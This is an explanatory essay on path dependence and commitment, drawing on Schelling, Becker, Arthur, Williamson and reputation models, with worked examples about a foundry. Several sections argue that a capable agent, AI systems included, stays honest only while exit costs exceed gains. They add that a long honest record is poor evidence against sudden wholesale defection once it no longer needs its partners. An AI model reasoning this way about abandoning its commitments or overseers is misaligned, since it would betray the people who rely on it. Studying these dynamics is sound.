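# How accumulated commitments, contracts and reputation narrow a capable agent's later options

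## What does it mean for past commitments to narrow an agent's options?

A commitment is an act that removes one of an agent's later options or gives the agent more to lose by taking it. The agent may be a person, a firm, a state or an AI system, and the act may be as formal as a treaty or as casual as a remark that other people will remember. An agent accumulates commitments over time, and together they shape what it can do next without losing too much.

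Suppose a foundry that casts engine blocks signs a five-year contract with one carmaker. It builds a plant beside the carmaker's assembly line and cuts moulds that fit only that carmaker's engines. It advertises that it has never missed a delivery, and it joins the committee where the carmaker and its suppliers settle technical standards. Two years into the contract, a wind turbine maker offers a much better price for the same furnace time.

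Before it signed, the foundry could have taken the turbine work and lost only the carmaker's order. If it took the work now, a court would probably award the carmaker damages, the moulds would be scrapped, and every other customer would hear that the foundry was less reliable than it had advertised. Smaller moves, such as raising the price mid-contract or shifting the plant to a cheaper town, would also do it more harm than before. The foundry is still physically able to do any of this, but its own earlier acts have given it more to lose. Path dependence is the general name for processes in which earlier choices change which later choices are open or worthwhile.

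### Why an agent might want fewer options

The foundry gained an order that no carmaker would have given it if it had stayed free to walk away. But an agent can also gain from the loss of freedom itself. The classic account of how this happens is the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956).

In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer would like to pay $16,000, but announcing that he will go no higher achieves little, because the seller knows that he would. If the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, then at $17,000 he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. The seller can see this and does best to take the $16,000, assuming he prefers that to keeping the house. If the forfeit were only $1,000, the buyer would still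 come out ahead at any price below $19,000, and the seller could push the price close to that.

Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He saw union officials use this tactic when they stirred up their members before wage talks, so that management could see that the officials would lose their posts if they settled for less. He also saw it when American officials negotiated under a law that Congress would not reconvene in time to change. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it used for five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations. The historian Philippe Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, also traces Schelling's essay to bargaining over foreign aid more than to the contest with the Soviet Union. The other party in those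 talks was usually an ally that the United States meant to keep dealing with.

The tactic works only if the other side sees the commitment and understands it. Otherwise the agent has given up flexibility for nothing. It can also fail when both sides commit themselves. If the seller has meanwhile bound himself to $19,000, there is no sale, although both would have preferred one at any price in between.

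The buyer's bet works against the seller, whereas a promise binds an agent for its partner's benefit, and the partner can waive it. Schelling's example is a corporation's legal capacity to be sued. A company that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money or find anyone to sign a contract with it, because it would face no penalty for breaking its promises. The foundry's contract is a promise of this kind.

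### Stakes that nobody meant to place

Schelling's buyer commits himself deliberately, but many commitments come about with much less deliberation. The sociologist Howard Becker explained these in *Notes on the Concept of Commitment* (1960) using the idea of a "side bet". A person makes a side bet by making an otherwise unrelated interest depend on continuing a line of activity. Becker observed that side bets often follow simply from taking part in organisations.

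An engineer might take a job for the salary and, ten years later, have a pension that shrinks if she leaves early, children at a school near the plant, and a detailed knowledge of procedures that no other employer uses. She never decided to tie herself to the firm, but a rival employer's higher salary now has to make up for what she would lose by leaving. Her side bets built up over years without her planning them, unlike the literal bet that Schelling's house buyer placed on purpose in one afternoon.

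According to Fontaine's *Behavioral Consistency in Economics and Sociology*, economists have treated commitment as a decision to bind oneself, while sociologists have treated it as something that social structure does to a person's decisions. Both nonetheless came to define commitment as closing off particular courses of action, intentionally or not. When an agent accumulates ties over years, much of this narrowing is probably unintentional.

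It is less certain that side bets keep people in place than the engineer's story suggests. *Becker's Side-Bet Theory of Commitment Revisited* (1997) reports that Cohen and Lowenberg pooled 50 studies in 1990 and found little support for the theory, though they also blamed severe limitations in how researchers had measured commitment. *Side-Bet Theory and the Three-Component Model of Organizational Commitment* (2004) describes a survey of 202 employees in which all seven categories of side bet correlated with "high-sacrifice continuance commitment", which means staying because leaving would mean giving up too much. This supports Becker, but it is fairly weak evidence because people with more to lose were simply reporting that they had more to lose, and the survey recorded intentions to leave, not departures. *Construct Validity of Measures of Becker's Side Bet Theory* (2000) found only partial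 support for Becker's categories. The answers of 327 working MBA students to a 32-item questionnaire fell into five groups, three of which closely matched his categories: bureaucratic arrangements, adjustment to a social position, and concerns outside work.

Side bets are easy to confuse with throwing good money after bad. *Life's chances and choices* (Drummond and Chell, 2001) distinguishes the two, arguing that people can become locked into a decision merely because time passes, without actively reinvesting in a failing project. The engineer would lose something real if she left tomorrow, so she isn't making a mistake about her past.

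### Four ties

A tie is any of four things that would make an agent worse off if it left: a promise or contract, a reputation, a place in an institution, or a sunk investment. The foundry has all four. Its contract exposes it to damages if it leaves. Its reputation for punctual delivery brings in customers who would otherwise ask for guarantees or a discount. Its committee seat gives it early word of new engines and a say in how the carmaker specifies them. Its moulds are a sunk investment because it has already paid for them and cannot recover the money by selling them to anyone else.

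The foundry chose the contract and the moulds deliberately. Its reputation grew out of several thousand ordinary deliveries, and the seat may have started as a favour to someone in the carmaker's engineering department.

### Options removed and options made dearer

Schelling's essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, published in 1960 and reissued in 1980. In a later chapter, Schelling (1980) defined making a commitment, a threat or a promise as visibly and irreversibly reducing some of one's own payoffs. He illustrated this with a game between two players, Row and Column. Column chooses left or right, and Row sees that choice before choosing top or bottom.

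| | Column chooses left | Column chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Row answers top | Row 2, Column 5 | Row 1, Column 0 |
| Row answers bottom | Row 0, Column 1 | Row 5, Column 2 |

If Column goes left, Row's best answer is top, and Column gets 5. If Column goes right, Row's best answer is bottom, and Column gets only 2. So Column goes left and Row ends up with 2.

Now suppose Row arranges beforehand to lose 5 points whenever Row answers top. Top is then worth −3 or −4 to Row, so Row will answer bottom whatever Column does. Column can see this and expects 1 point from going left and 2 from going right. Column therefore goes right, and Row gets 5 points without incurring the penalty.

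Row could still answer top, but the penalty makes that move worth less, and the commitment holds only if the penalty is large enough. After Column has gone left, top is worth 2 points more to Row than bottom before the penalty is subtracted. With a penalty of only 1, Row would still have broken the commitment, and Column would have known this in advance.

Some commitments do remove an option entirely. If a bank vault has a time lock, the manager cannot open it for a robber even if he wants to. Schelling also mentions two countries that want to keep an island out of military use and may have to destroy its usefulness to make their agreement hold. Such cases are rare, and many commitments that look final can be escaped at some loss. In the house buyer's case, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, pointing out that otherwise the house will sell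 for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. Schelling's remedy was to bet with so many people that gathering them all would cost too much, which makes escape more expensive but not impossible.

### Comparing the gain with the exit cost

If most commitments only make an option dearer, the natural thing to ask is how dear, and compared with what. Defection means breaking a commitment because doing so pays. (A foundry that misses a delivery because its furnace exploded has broken its word but has not defected.) Let G be the gain from breaking the commitment: what the agent would earn by leaving, minus what it would earn by staying over the same period, before it bears any of the costs of leaving. The exit cost is everything else that the agent would lose, from now on, by breaking the commitment. An agent that goes by its own interest keeps the commitment while

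G ≤ exit cost = enforceable penalties + lost future dealings + cost of disentangling + value stranded in specific investments.

A penalty matters only to the extent that an enforcer, such as a court, a regulator or a group of partners, could impose it. Lost future dealings are the profits the agent would have made on later business with this partner or with anyone who hears about the breach. The prospect of losing these profits can sustain an agreement that no court enforces. Schelling thought that many agreements hold only because each side expects future bargains to be worth more than the immediate gain from cheating. Disentangling means paying for lawyers, removals and retraining. Stranded value is the difference between what an asset is worth inside the relationship and what it would fetch in its next best use.

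The foundry has three years left on its contract with the carmaker. Over that time, it would make $6 million in profit from the carmaker or $13 million from the turbine maker, so G is $7 million. The following losses, all in today's money, count against that gain.

| What the foundry would lose by leaving | $ million |
|---|---|
| Damages: a claim for $4 million with a 75% chance of success | 3.0 |
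| Future dealings: no renewal, and worse terms from other customers | 2.5 |
| Disentangling: lawyers and refitted furnaces | 0.5 |
| Stranded value: moulds that the carmaker would buy for $2 million at the end of the contract, and that would fetch $0.5 million now | 1.5 |
| Exit cost | 7.5 |

The foundry stays, by a margin of half a million dollars. If the turbine maker improves its offer by $1 million, the foundry goes.

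It is easy to count the same loss twice in this sum. Suppose the moulds cost $6 million to make. That money is gone whether the foundry stays or leaves, so it doesn't belong in the table. The foundry also can't enter the profit the moulds would help to earn, because the profit on the present contract has already been subtracted from G and the profit on a renewal is already counted under future dealings. The only amount left to enter for the moulds is the money from their sale at the end. The committee seat has no line of its own because its value lies in the orders it helps to win, which are already counted. The four ties therefore don't match the four costs one to one, because a tie can contribute to several costs and a cost can reflect several ties. An observer who entered the moulds at $6 million would put the exit cost at $12 million and wrongly predict that the foundry would turn down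 the improved offer.

The comparison leaves out conscience. Some people keep promises because they think they should, even at a loss, so the inequality will predict defections that never happen. It applies to agents who keep their commitments only out of self-interest.

We still need to find out what makes the exit cost grow for an agent in the foundry's position, and what makes it shrink as the agent becomes more capable. Suppose the foundry buys up its competitors. The carmaker now has nowhere else to go and will renew no matter what the foundry has done, and the other customers will stay despite their doubts. The $2.5 million for future dealings drops out, so the exit cost falls to $5 million and the original turbine offer is worth breaking the contract for, even though the contract and the court haven't changed. Evidence that breaking a commitment is costly therefore doesn't establish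 that it stays costly for an agent that no longer needs its partners.

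## How do separate commitments add up to something hard to leave?

The foundry's exit cost was $7.5 million two years into one contract. Over a longer period, the foundry would sign more contracts, buy more equipment and join more committees, each of which would probably add to the cost of leaving. Separate commitments can also strengthen one another. One commitment may make the next one in the same direction more attractive, so that an agent commits itself much further than it planned to. And if an agent has to keep or break several commitments together, it may keep some that it would have broken on their own.

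### When each step makes the next more attractive

The economist Brian Arthur built the best-known model of the first process. His *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and people may drive on either side of the road. The first drivers choose fairly randomly. Once one side gets ahead, the next driver does better to join it, and eventually everyone drives on that side. Even an observer who knew every driver's preferences couldn't have predicted which side would win, and small inducements to individual drivers wouldn't change the outcome afterwards.

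Arthur's formal model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) has two technologies, A and B. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, as their old machines wear out. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each purchase improves the chosen technology for later buyers, because makers and users learn from experience. Each buyer takes whichever technology is worth more to them at the time and keeps it.

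Suppose a buyer's favourite technology is worth 10 at the start and the other 6.5, and each earlier purchase of a technology adds 1 to its value. While neither technology is more than three purchases ahead, all buyers choose their favourites, and the lead moves up or down by one at random, as if by coin toss. The table shows how A's growing lead affects a buyer who initially preferred B.

| A's lead over B, in purchases | Value of A minus value of B, to a buyer who started out preferring B |
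|---|---|
| 0 | −3.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 16.5 |

When A's lead reaches four, the next B-lover buys A. That purchase widens the lead, so every later buyer chooses A too. With these numbers, one technology gains a lead of four after 16 purchases on average, and each is equally likely to win. More generally, buyers abandon their favourite when the other technology's lead is larger than their initial preference divided by the value that each purchase adds.

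A subsidy of 1 for B would win back the B-lovers when the lead is four, but it would take more than 16.5 once the lead reaches 20. People usually use "lock-in" to mean that switching remains possible but keeps getting more expensive.

The result depends on increasing returns. If each purchase instead made a technology less attractive, as when dam builders use up the best hydroelectric sites, buyers would shift towards whichever technology was behind until the two had equal shares. Arthur noted that even with increasing returns, both technologies can survive if the benefits of experience run out early enough.

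In Arthur's model, the market gets stuck, but each buyer chooses only once and so never becomes more committed over time. The model fits a single agent like the foundry only if the agent's successive decisions take the place of the successive buyers, with each decision raising the value of making the same one again.

### From machines to institutions

The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that the conditions Arthur had found in technology are at least as common in political life. Arthur listed four. Large set-up costs give an agent a reason to stick with what it has already set up. People get better at whatever they do repeatedly. Some activities are worth more when others do the same thing. EH.Net's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway, which gains more from a track gauge when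 more of its connecting lines use that gauge. Finally, people try to back the option they expect to win, which helps it to win.

All four can apply to an institution. When a government sets up a public pension scheme, officials learn its rules, employers build their payrolls around it, and workers save less because they expect to draw on it. After thirty years, a different scheme might be better in theory, but switching would mean redoing all of this. Leaving has become harder because many people have sensibly made plans expecting the scheme to stay, even though no one has increased the penalty for leaving.

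Pierson thought that such processes are often harder to reverse in politics than in business. A badly run company loses customers to its competitors, but a badly run ministry usually has no competitor. A politician who reforms an institution faces the drawbacks before the next election, while most of the benefits come under a successor. The people who design institutions also deliberately make them hard to change. They expect their opponents to hold office one day, and often they can keep an institution out of their opponents' control only by adopting rules that put it beyond their own control too.

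He supported the argument with Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled at least 1% of the population (or half that, for single-sex associations). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the 1% mark for at least five decades, and ten were still above it a century or more after their founding. Increasing returns would produce this persistence, but so would the simpler possibility that the associations kept offering something people wanted, and these figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

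Pierson also described a kind of self-reinforcement that Arthur's model lacks. An actor with authority can use it to rewrite the rules in its own favour, which gives it more authority to do so again. Over time, an institution may therefore constrain its weaker members more, while its strongest member becomes more able to loosen its own constraints.

Jedlička (2026) applies the idea to AI development in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that early choices about training data, safety procedures and whether to release a model's weights leave "foundational imprints" on later systems. In that argument, mainly developers and governments lose options, and an AI system that inherits an imprint has not made a promise to anyone.

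### A past choice that is still worth keeping

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that people infer far too much from lock-in, because a choice can persist for decades without anyone having made an avoidable mistake.

Suppose the foundry has an old furnace that costs $80 per tonne of metal to run. A new design would cost $60 per tonne to run, plus $30 per tonne to cover its purchase price. Engineers would call the old furnace inferior, and a foundry starting from nothing would buy the new one. But this foundry already owns the old furnace, and $80 is less than the new one's total of $90, so it should keep using it. When the old furnace wears out, the foundry has to pay for a furnace either way, so it switches to the new design. The earlier purchase shaped what the foundry did for years, but at no point could it have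 done better by acting differently.

Liebowitz and Margolis called a case like this first-degree path dependence. They used "second-degree" for choices that people regret only because of information nobody had at the time. Only third-degree path dependence involves a real failure, in which people knew of a better option within reach and still didn't take it. They argued that writers on lock-in tended to give evidence for the first two kinds and then draw conclusions that required the third.

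They tested this on one of Arthur's numerical examples, in which the first buyer gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, although B would be better for everyone if more than 30 people adopted it. Arthur had the first buyer choose A and everyone else follow. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that buyers who could see the payoffs and expected a large market would all choose B. If the high payoffs went only to latecomers, buyers would have a reason to wait. And if somebody owned B, the owner could subsidise the first few buyers and recover the money from later ones. None of these responses is possible in Arthur's model, which assumes that buyers can't wait, don't need to form expectations, and choose between technologies that nobody owns.

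Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical case was the home video recorder. They pointed out that Sony's Betamax had the early lead, with the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. When RCA began selling VHS machines in 1977, they recorded for four hours against Betamax's two, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. This contradicts the popular account, which Arthur repeated, that VHS beat a better format because it got ahead early. Even in a market with increasing returns, Sony's early lead gave it very little protection against a product that buyers preferred.

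Pierson agreed that patents and capital markets help carry a promising product through its unprofitable early years, but he pointed out that no one can patent a constitution or raise venture capital for a new legal system. He also thought that asking whether an outcome was avoidable is useful for policy advice but much less useful for explaining why the outcome lasted.

For an agent's commitments, the objection changes what lock-in means more than how strong it is. The foundry keeps its old furnace because that is cheaper than replacing it. A perfectly rational foundry would do the same, so this one is not trapped. But it will keep the furnace only as long as doing so is cheaper. If a new furnace cost $15 per tonne to buy instead of $30, the total would be $75 per tonne and the foundry would scrap the old one that year.

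### From many possible partners to one

Commitments to a particular partner build up slightly differently from commitments to a technology or an institution. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, called this process the "fundamental transformation".

Before the carmaker chose its foundry, half a dozen foundries could have bid for the work on roughly equal terms. Suppose the carmaker now wants a new aluminium engine block, and its foundry builds a $10 million casting line that can make nothing else. The line is a relationship-specific investment, meaning one that is worth much less outside the relationship it was made for. If the carmaker later wanted to move the work, another foundry would have to build its own line and learn to cast the block. If the foundry wanted to leave, it could sell the line for perhaps $3 million. Each side now depends on the other, even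 without an exclusive contract.

Each side can now exploit the other. Suppose the carmaker promised payments that would give the foundry $12 million above its running costs over the life of the line. Once the line exists, the foundry is better off running it for anything above $3 million than selling it. The carmaker could go back on its promise, offer a little more than $3 million, and gain almost $9 million. The foundry can also threaten to stop deliveries when the carmaker has no other supplier. If either side foresees this and has no protection, the line may never get built, although both would have profited from it.

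One form of protection is a hostage, which here means something of value that a party forfeits if it breaks its word. If the carmaker deposits $9.5 million with a bank and loses it on breaking the payment promise, it no longer profits from a breach that gains it less than $9 million. The deposit is also evidence that the carmaker intends to keep its promise, since a carmaker planning to cheat would be reluctant to put up the money.

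If the foundry gets the deposit after a breach, it receives some compensation, but it also has a reason to provoke a dispute and claim that the carmaker broke its word. Williamson therefore concluded that the safest hostage is one that the giver values highly and the holder can't use. The drawback is that such a hostage deters a breach but doesn't compensate the holder if one happens.

Companies can also exchange hostages through specialised investments. The carmaker might buy $8 million of machining equipment that works only with this foundry's blocks. If the foundry stopped delivering, the equipment would be nearly worthless, so the carmaker has to take any threat to stop deliveries seriously and can't push the price down as far. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, described such commitments as reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship. He contrasted them with credible threats,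 which one side makes alone to gain an advantage over a rival, and observed that both mainly involve specialised, irreversible investments.

### Money that is already spent

Avinash Dixit's *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980) analysed how firms use investment to threaten rivals. In his model, an established firm builds capacity before a rival decides whether to enter its market. Suppose each unit of capacity costs $20 to build and $30 to run, and the price would fall to $40 if the rival entered. The established firm would not build new capacity to sell at that price, because it would spend $50 to earn $40. But if it has already built the capacity, it will keep producing, because each unit earns $10 more than it costs to run. The rival foresees this and stays out, because it would have to pay the full $50 per unit itself.

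This works only because the firm can't get its money back. If it could sell the capacity for the $20 it cost, then using a unit would mean giving up $20 as well as paying $30, and the firm would do better to sell the capacity as soon as the rival arrived. Dixit also found that, if both firms would respond to each other sensibly after entry, the established firm never profits from building capacity and leaving it idle as a warning.

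Pankaj Ghemawat, in *Commitment: The Dynamic of Strategy* (1991), argued that a small number of investments like this explain why companies' strategies change so slowly. He added that a company can narrow its options by giving up resources as well as by acquiring them. If the foundry dismissed the engineers who knew how to cast turbine parts, it would take years to assemble another team, so turbine work would be harder to take up even if the foundry owed the carmaker nothing.

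In all of these cases, money that an agent has already spent affects what it does next. This is consistent with the economic principle that sunk costs should not affect later decisions, which is why the foundry's exit cost left out the price of its moulds. The price of a furnace is a sunk cost, but a working furnace is still useful, so having one can affect what the foundry decides. Pierson avoided the term "sunk costs" because the adaptations he had in mind go on producing benefits.

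One way to separate the two is to ask what the agent would do if the asset had been a gift. The foundry would run a free furnace at $80 per tonne just as it runs the one it paid for, so its decision is rational. If it would scrap a free furnace but kept this one because it cost so much, it would be committing the sunk-cost fallacy, which means continuing with something because of what one has already put into it.

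The psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer ran a similar test on real customers in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). Sixty people who came to buy season tickets at a university theatre were randomly assigned to pay the full $15 or get a discount of $2 or $7. The tickets were all for the same ten plays, so only the price paid could account for a systematic difference in attendance. Over the first five plays, the people who had paid full price went to about four on average, while both discount groups went to about 3.3.

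The effect did not last, as the experimenters found no reliable difference between the groups over the second half of the season. The experiment was also small, and buying a theatre ticket is very different from investing in a casting line. Still, it suggests that people stick to their commitments partly because they mistakenly treat what they have already spent as a reason to continue. An agent that reasoned better would not make that mistake, but it would still have a reason to stay if it owned a working furnace.

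### Ten linked contracts

Commitments to different partners can also be linked, so that breaking one puts the others at risk. Lenders create such links with cross-default clauses, which let them demand their money back if the borrower defaults on another loan. Reputation can link commitments informally if everyone who hears of a breach stops dealing with the agent.

In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (1990), Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston studied whether such links make it easier for companies that compete in several markets to keep prices high. A company that undercuts its rivals in one market can expect retaliation in all of them, which makes the punishment larger. But a company that expects retaliation everywhere has no reason to cheat in only one market, so it will cheat in all of them at once, and the temptation grows along with the punishment. Bernheim and Whinston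 showed that the links make no difference when the companies and markets are identical and costs per unit don't change with output. When markets differ, links can help, because the threat of losing cooperation in a market where it is easily worth keeping can sustain it in a market where it isn't worth keeping on its own.

Suppose an agent has ten contracts, and breaking any one of them ends them all. The agent gets 3 from each contract it breaks and 2 from each it keeps. If it breaks just one, it gets 3 and loses the other nine, so if it breaks any, it should break them all. It gets 30 from breaking all ten and 20 from keeping them, so it breaks them all. It would have done the same without the link, because it gets more from breaking each contract than from keeping it.

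Now suppose only five contracts are like this, and the other five offer a gain of 1 from breach and are worth 4 if kept.

| | Gain from breaking all ten | Value of keeping all ten | What the agent does when linked | What it does when unlinked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten contracts offering 3 and 2 | 30 | 20 | Breaks all ten | Breaks all ten |
| Five offering 3 and 2, five offering 1 and 4 | 20 | 30 | Keeps all ten | Breaks five, keeps five |

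In the mixed case, the link keeps the agent from breaking five of its contracts, which leaves it 10 better off if its partners can foresee breaches. Without the link, those partners would not have signed the five contracts it was going to break, and the agent would have had only the five sound ones, worth 20. With the link, it makes 30 from all ten. The agent would do better without the link only if its partners did not foresee the breaches, since it could then collect 15 from the five breaches and 20 from the contracts it kept, for a total of 35. Schelling's house buyer gained in the same way, by giving up a freedom.

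Sound contracts can support only a limited number of tempting ones. Each of the five sound contracts is worth 3 more kept than broken, or 15 in total, and each tempting contract is worth 1 more broken than kept. The agent can therefore take on 15 tempting contracts and still keep every contract. If it signs a sixteenth, breaking all 21 brings 53 and keeping them brings 52, so it breaks them all, including the five it would never have broken on their own.

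A rise in temptation has a similar effect. If the gain from breaking each contract in the mixed set of ten rises by 2, breaking all ten brings 40 and keeping them brings 30, so the agent leaves everything. If the contracts were separate, it would still keep the five sound ones, because breaking each would bring 3 and keeping it is worth 4. Linked commitments discourage small breaches, so an agent that honours every small promise for years might look increasingly reliable to an observer. That record is poor evidence about whether the agent would leave everything at once, which is the choice the observer needs to watch.

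This assumes that the other partners would end their contracts after a breach that did them no harm. Each would be giving up a profitable arrangement to punish the agent, and some might prefer to overlook the breach. The more partners who overlook it, the less breaking one contract endangers the others.

Keeping the contracts also changes the agent. It earns money, trains staff, and learns how its partners work. Some of this, such as knowledge of procedures that only one partner uses, makes leaving less attractive. But if the foundry learns from the carmaker how to machine engine blocks, it may eventually be able to sell finished engines without the carmaker. Savings don't change whether the gain from breach exceeds the exit cost, but they let an agent pay for a worthwhile exit that it couldn't afford before, for instance because the damages fell due before the new income arrived.

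In the mixed set of ten contracts, keeping is worth 10 more than breaking. Suppose that the agent learns enough from each year of keeping the contracts to raise its gain from breaking each one by 0.3, while the value of keeping them stays the same. The total gain from breaking them rises by 3 a year, from 20 to 29 after three years and 32 after four. During the fourth year it passes 30, the value of keeping them, and the agent does best to break all ten.

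## When is a good reputation worth more than a broken promise would gain?

Many agreements have no court to enforce them. A government that stops paying its foreign lenders is hard to sue, and a diner whose hamburger tastes worse than last week's has no claim that a judge would hear. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studied agreements that no outsider enforces. A party to one stops if and only if it would gain more now by stopping than it expects to gain from carrying on. Of the items in the foundry's exit cost, usually only the loss of future dealings deters a party from breaking such an agreement.

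### The condition for keeping a promise that nobody enforces

Let g be the one-time gain from breaking the promise, and let v be the extra amount the agent earns in each period when its partners trust it. A gain next period is worth δ times the same gain now, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, $100 next year is worth $90 today, and $100 the year after is worth $81.

If a breach today costs the agent its partners' trust from the next period onwards, it loses

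δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ).

(Call the sum S. It equals its first term plus δ times itself, so S = δv + δS, and solving for S gives the right-hand side.) The agent therefore keeps the promise if

g ≤ δv/(1 − δ), which is the same as δ ≥ g/(g + v).

Suppose g is 100 and v is 10. The agent keeps its promise if δ is at least 100/110, or 0.909, which corresponds to an interest rate of at most 10% per period. If the agent then learns to supply for itself most of what its partners used to provide, so that v falls to 2, δ must be at least 100/102, or 0.980, which corresponds to an interest rate of at most 2%.

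| Value per period of being trusted | Lowest δ at which the agent keeps its promise | Worth of future dealings if δ is 0.95 | What an agent with δ of 0.95 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 190 | Keeps the promise |
| 2 | 0.980 | 38 | Breaks it |

The agent in the table might have kept every promise for thirty years before it learned to supply itself. The inequality has no term for that record, which matters only because it leads partners to keep trusting the agent. A reputation binds an agent only through the future dealings it makes possible, so an agent that no longer wants those dealings may have very little reason to protect even a spotless record.

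The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that future dealings will never happen. Suppose the agent multiplies the value of future gains by 0.97 for each year it has to wait, and its partner has a 5% chance of going out of business each year. Its effective δ is 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.92, which is just high enough to make keeping the promise worthwhile when v is 10. If the chance of closure rises to 10%, δ falls to about 0.87 and the agent gains more by cheating.

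Slow detection has a similar effect. Suppose an agent with a δ of 0.95 and a v of 10 can cheat for two periods before anyone notices. It gains 100 now and 100 next period, together worth 195 today. It loses future dealings worth only about 180, because the loss starts a period later. If its partners had noticed at once, it would have stayed honest.

### Why honest dealing has to be profitable

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that a firm may break a promise even when everyone can see who keeps their word. They assumed that all customers hear about any cheating by the next period, never forget it, and never again trust the cheat's claims about quality. But in a perfectly competitive market, the price just covers the firm's costs, including what its owners could earn elsewhere, so a firm that loses all its customers loses nothing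 of value.

Suppose a sound casting costs $90 to make and a poor one costs $80, and customers can't tell them apart until they have used them. At a price of $90, an honest foundry makes no profit, while a dishonest one makes $10 per casting for a year and then leaves the business. If the interest rate is 10%, honesty is as profitable as cheating only if the foundry makes at least $1 per casting every year, so the price has to be at least $91. Customers may happily pay the extra dollar, since otherwise the market would offer only poor castings.

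In Klein and Leffler's full model, a cheating firm also expands its output to take advantage of the high price, which raises the premium customers need to pay. They still found that a premium large enough to deter cheating exists under most conditions. At an interest rate of 5%, it exists as long as cheating doesn't increase a firm's output by more than 20 times what it would sell honestly.

New firms would normally enter such a market and compete the premium away. Klein and Leffler argued that firms instead compete by spending on things with no resale value, such as advertising. The premium then repays that spending, and a firm that cheats loses that repayment. The theory requires that a firm caught cheating can't return under a new name. That assumption is safer for a foundry than for an agent that can easily get a new identity.

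Partners can also strengthen an agreement by postponing the agent's reward, because the agent can still lose a reward it has not yet received. *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002) examines a series of agreements between two parties, only one of which can renege. It proves that every efficient series must, after a finite time, reach a stage that gives this party the most it could get from any efficient series. In the table above, partners could keep the self-sufficient agent honest by making their trust worth about 5.3 a period to it instead of 2. They would do so only if its honesty was worth the extra 3.3 to them.

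### The trouble with a known last round

The inequality assumes that there is always a chance of another round. Suppose instead that an agent and a customer know they will deal exactly ten times. Ignore the wait between rounds, and let g be 100 and v be 12. After the first round, being trusted in the remaining nine rounds is worth 108. That is more than the 100 the agent would gain by cheating, so the promise looks safe.

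But in round ten, there are no future dealings to protect, so the agent will cheat. The customer knows this and won't trust the agent in round ten, however it has behaved before. The agent's conduct in round nine therefore has no effect on round ten, so the agent will cheat in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to round eight and all the way back to round one, so the customer never trusts the agent at all.

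Now suppose that after every round there is a 90% chance of another. The two still deal ten times on average, and the agent's future dealings are again worth 108 (0.9 × 12 / 0.1). This time the promise can hold in every round, because the agent never knows that the current round is the last.

The best-known version of this argument is the economist Reinhard Selten's "chain-store paradox". A chain has shops in many towns and faces one potential competitor in each, one town after another. When a competitor opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both of them. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) explains that the chain has no reason to fight in the last town, where no later competitors remain to deter, so it has no reason to fight in the one before, and so on back to the first. Even a competitor that has watched the chain fight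 every earlier rival should therefore expect it to share. This is a paradox because starting a few early price wars seems a sensible way to frighten off later competitors.

The theory's prediction that an established firm won't start a price war against new competitors is hard to believe. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9* of a course at MIT, imagined 1,000 potential competitors, the first hundred of whom open for business and all meet a price war. By then the theory has been wrong a hundred times in a row, so competitor 101 would be taking a risk by relying on it.

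### A small doubt about the agent's motives

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) removed the paradox by having the competitors believe there is a small chance that the chain is "tough", meaning that it prefers a price war to sharing the market. The chain is in fact an ordinary one, which in each town earns more than 1 if the competitor stays out, 0 if it shares the market, and −1 if it fights.

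If the ordinary chain shares, everyone learns that it isn't tough, all the remaining competitors open, and the chain earns nothing more. If it fights, it loses 1, but competitors still don't know whether it is tough. When many towns are left, fighting is the better choice. The competitors can predict this, so they stay out and the chain rarely has to fight.

Even a tiny doubt about whether the chain is tough can deter competitors. Suppose a competitor would gain 0.5 by opening if the chain shared the market and lose 0.5 if it fought. A one-in-a-thousand chance of facing a tough chain is then enough to keep competitors out as long as more than ten towns remain, because the doubt needed to deter them halves with each additional town and is 1/1,024 after ten halvings. With 1,000 towns, the ordinary chain does as well as a tough one in roughly the first 990, and competitors may test its bluff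 only near the end.

Milgrom and Roberts found the same pattern in a model where competitors instead suspect that the chain may be following a fixed rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. They pointed out that without some such doubt, nobody has reason to treat past conduct as a guide to future conduct. They also found that a chain will give up more profit to protect its reputation when it has more towns ahead and a higher discount factor.

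Even when others are unsure of an agent's motives, its future dealings must be valuable enough to make its reputation worth protecting. Kreps and Wilson showed that if the chain earns an amount a in each town where the competitor stays out, and its discount factor is below 1/(a + 1), it gives in at the first challenge. This is the threshold g/(g + v) with g = 1, which the chain saves by sharing the market instead of fighting a price war, and v = a, which it gains from each later competitor it deters.

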